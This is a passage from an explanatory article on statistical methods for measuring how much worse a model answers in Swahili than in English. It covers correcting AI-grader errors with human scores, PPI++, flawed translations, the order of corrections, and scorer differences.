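A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI grader. The best weight depends on how well the AI grader's verdicts predict the human ones. For the Swahili answers, the best weight is about 0.54, so the estimate becomes 56% + 0.54 × (70% − 72%) = 54.9%.

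The table compares the methods when people score 200 answers per language and the AI grader alone scores another 1,000. Each figure is the 95% margin of error, in percentage points.

| Method | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | ±5.3 | ±6.9 | ±8.7 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±4.8 | ±10.6 | ±11.6 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 | ±6.6 | ±7.8 |
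| PPI++ | ±3.6 | ±5.8 | ±6.8 |

In Swahili, the correction with sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate of the share of good answers than the human scores alone. It uses the human scores only to estimate the AI grader's error rates, although they also measure that share directly. Lee and colleagues found that human scoring alone was more precise than their correction for all seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between two answers. If half of the answers are good and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than human scoring alone, even with unlimited AI scores.

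Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples. For pass-or-fail scores, they showed that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the evaluator can draw a random sample from the answers under test.

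More human scores narrow the margin for the gap under PPI++. It falls to about 5 points with 400 double-scored answers per language and rises to about 13 with only 50.

Prediction-powered inference can give wrong results if the human-scored answers come from a different source than the answers being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator reuses Swahili answers from an older, weaker model, of which only 40% are good. The AI grader passes 62% of them, which is 22 points too many. Subtracting 22 points from the new model's 70% pass rate gives 48% instead of 54.5%. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity still gives 54.5%, provided that these are the same for both models' answers. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason.

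### Borrowed error rates

If the English error rates are also used for Swahili, the correction cannot account for a grader that is more lenient in one language. It only multiplies the observed gap by a constant, which is 1/0.85 in the constructed case. The corrected Swahili rate would then be (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 70.6%, and the gap would be 11.8 points instead of 27.8.

Even within one language, a grader's errors can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two AI models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate human-scored samples put Gemma 14.9 points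 ahead, with a confidence interval of 6 to 24 points that excluded the true difference of 4.8. The grader was hardly better than chance at recognising Gemma's correct answers, and none of the methods fully corrected for this.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model and the difference in J between models. The same figures are useful for comparing languages. In the constructed case, J is 0.85 in English and 0.55 in Swahili. With 200 double-scored answers per language, the difference of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it is large enough to show that the grader works less well in Swahili. A difference near zero would be weaker evidence that the grader works the same way in both languages, because a small sample can miss a real difference, and sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions without changing J.

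The correction also divides by J, so as J approaches zero, small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a grader that is better than random guessing. PPI++ is more robust to a useless grader, because the best weight on the grader's scores falls towards zero, leaving only the human scores.

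### Flawed items and the model's share

After correcting for the grader, the evaluator can turn to the items. Suppose a DIF analysis flags some items and bilingual readers confirm that a fifth of the Swahili versions are flawed. The corrected pass rate is 80% in English and 25% in Swahili on the flawed items, and 83% and 62% on the rest. Dropping the flawed items reduces the gap from 27.8 to 21 points.

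The observed 10-point gap now has three parts. The intervals assume that the readers identified the flawed items correctly and that the grader's error rates are the same on flawed and sound items.

| Source | Calculation | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 83 − 62 | 21.0 | 10 to 32 |
| Items | 27.8 − 21.0 | 6.8 | 3 to 10 |
| Grader | 10.0 − 27.8 | −17.8 | −28 to −8 |

The grader's share is negative because its leniency reduced the measured gap by almost 18 points. The 200 double-scored answers are enough to show that each share differs from zero, but too few to estimate its size precisely. If the grader's error rates differ between flawed and sound items, the evaluator has to estimate them separately, and the flawed items have only about 40 double-scored answers per language. The interval for the items' share then widens, running from 0 to 13 points.

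In Yeom and colleagues' study, exact matching removed the AI grader's errors and left a Hindi gap of 19.8 points, but defective items may account for part of that gap. The researchers checked a sample of 24 items per language and found major defects in up to 10 of the items in Chinese and Hindi, but in only 2 in English. For example, some fractions in the answer options had turned into dates. They therefore treat 19.8 points as an upper limit on the effect of asking in Hindi, because exact matching cannot distinguish a wrong answer caused by the model from one caused by a corrupted option.

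Retranslating a flawed item is usually better than dropping it. Dropping items can change the mix of topics, and it can shrink the gap even when the items are sound. Suppose a model passes 83% of 1,000 sound items in English and 62% in another language, and an evaluator drops 50 that the model passed only in English. The rates become 82.1% and 65.3%, and the gap falls from 21 to 16.8 points. To avoid this, evaluators can use other models' answers to flag items, and drop or retranslate an item only if a reader finds a fault.

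The model's share is what remains after the other corrections, so it includes any error they missed. DIF analysis does not detect a translation that makes every item slightly harder, or an advantage from memorized English questions, so the model's share includes both. The 21 points measure a loss of ability only if the evaluator has reason to think these effects are small.

### The shares depend on the order

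The evaluator could have dropped the flawed items before correcting for the grader. On the sound items, the AI grader passes 80.6% of the English answers and 74.1% of the Swahili ones, so the observed gap falls from 10 to 6.5 points. Correcting for the grader then raises it to 21 points.

| Order of the steps | Items | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader first | 6.8 | −17.8 | 21.0 |
| Items first | 3.5 | −14.5 | 21.0 |
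| Average of both orders | 5.2 | −16.2 | 21.0 |

The items' share almost halves because the lenient grader passes 40% of bad Swahili answers, so its scores miss many of the failures that the flawed items cause. The model's share does not change, because it is the gap that remains after both corrections.

The order of corrections can even change the sign of a share. Peter and colleagues reduced Gemma 3 27B's Bengali gap from 53.2 to 8.8 points by correcting the scoring program and the questions. If the program is corrected first, it accounts for 41.2 points and the questions for 3.2. If the questions are corrected first, they account for −2.8 points and the program for 47.2. For GPT-5 in French, the order hardly matters, since the questions account for either 6.4 or 6.0 points.

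Neither order of correction is the right one, so an evaluator can publish the shares from both orders or their average, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Readers can calculate the shares themselves if the evaluator publishes the gap before any correction, after each correction alone and after both.

### When human scorers differ by language

Correcting an AI grader with human scores makes those scores the standard. If the Swahili scorers are stricter than the English ones and fail a tenth of the answers that deserve to pass, the corrected Swahili rate falls from 54.5% to 49.1%. The corrected gap grows by 5.5 points, and an evaluator would attribute most of that increase to the model. The confidence intervals do not account for this error, because the formulas treat the human scores as correct.

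In Yeom and colleagues' study, five researchers reviewed six languages, with only one reviewer per language. A difference between languages could therefore come from the reviewers instead. People can also disagree within one language. When Samway and colleagues had two people rate 100 answers on a five-point scale, the two gave the same rating to only 56% of the answers, although 95% of the ratings were within one point of each other.

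Having the same bilingual people score both languages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a person can be stricter in one language than in the other. The evaluator can check for this by including some answers in both languages in each scorer's batches, with the two versions far enough apart that the scorer doesn't recognise the second. The check needs a large sample. If a scorer judges 50 pairs and passes 7 only in English and 2 only in Swahili, the scorer seems 10 points stricter in Swahili, but the margin of error is about 11 points.

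*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends documenting scorers' language skills and subject knowledge, and notes that people who don't know a text's dialect may judge it differently.

### When no qualified scorer is available

Sometimes no one qualified is available to judge the answers, for example medical answers in Swahili. The best alternative is often a test with numeric or multiple-choice answers, which a program can score by exact match as long as it recognises each language's number formats. Even this limited test can show whether a large gap exists.

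Evaluators can also construct answers of known quality, as Zhu did from 300 prepared sentences, half of them correct points and half plausible but incorrect replacements. A translator who knows no science could translate these sentences into Swahili, and the evaluator could combine them into thousands of answers with known correct scores. The evaluator could then estimate the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity in Swahili by having it grade these answers. These estimates may be too high because real answers contain subtler mistakes. AI graders made almost no errors on an earlier, easier set of Zhu's.

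An evaluator can also translate a sample of the model's Swahili answers into English and have English-speaking experts score them. The translator needs to know Swahili but not medicine. The result depends on whether the translator preserved the model's mistakes, so a second translator should check some of the answers.

Using more AI graders is a weaker substitute. When Mahmood and colleagues used their formula to remove each grader's individual leanings, agreement between a panel of five AI graders and people rose from 68.7% to 76.6% on answers in seven languages. The formula did not remove any leniency that all the graders shared. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compares 42 AI graders with human scores in eight Indian languages, also warns against treating agreement among AI graders as agreement with people.

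An evaluator who has no estimate of the grader's errors in Swahili can still show how much the result depends on them. The table keeps the corrected English rate at 82.4% and the grader's sensitivity in Swahili at 0.95, and varies only the specificity.

| Specificity in Swahili | Corrected Swahili rate | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70.6% | 11.8 points |
| 0.75 | 64.3% | 18.1 points |
| 0.60 | 54.5% | 27.8 points |
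| 0.50 | 44.4% | 37.9 points |

All of these gaps have the same sign, so the evaluator can say that the model's Swahili answers are worse, unless the grader also marks many good ones wrong. With a specificity of 0.90, for example, the gap would disappear if the sensitivity in Swahili were 0.83. The evaluator would still not know the size of the gap, or how much of it comes from the model and how much from the items.
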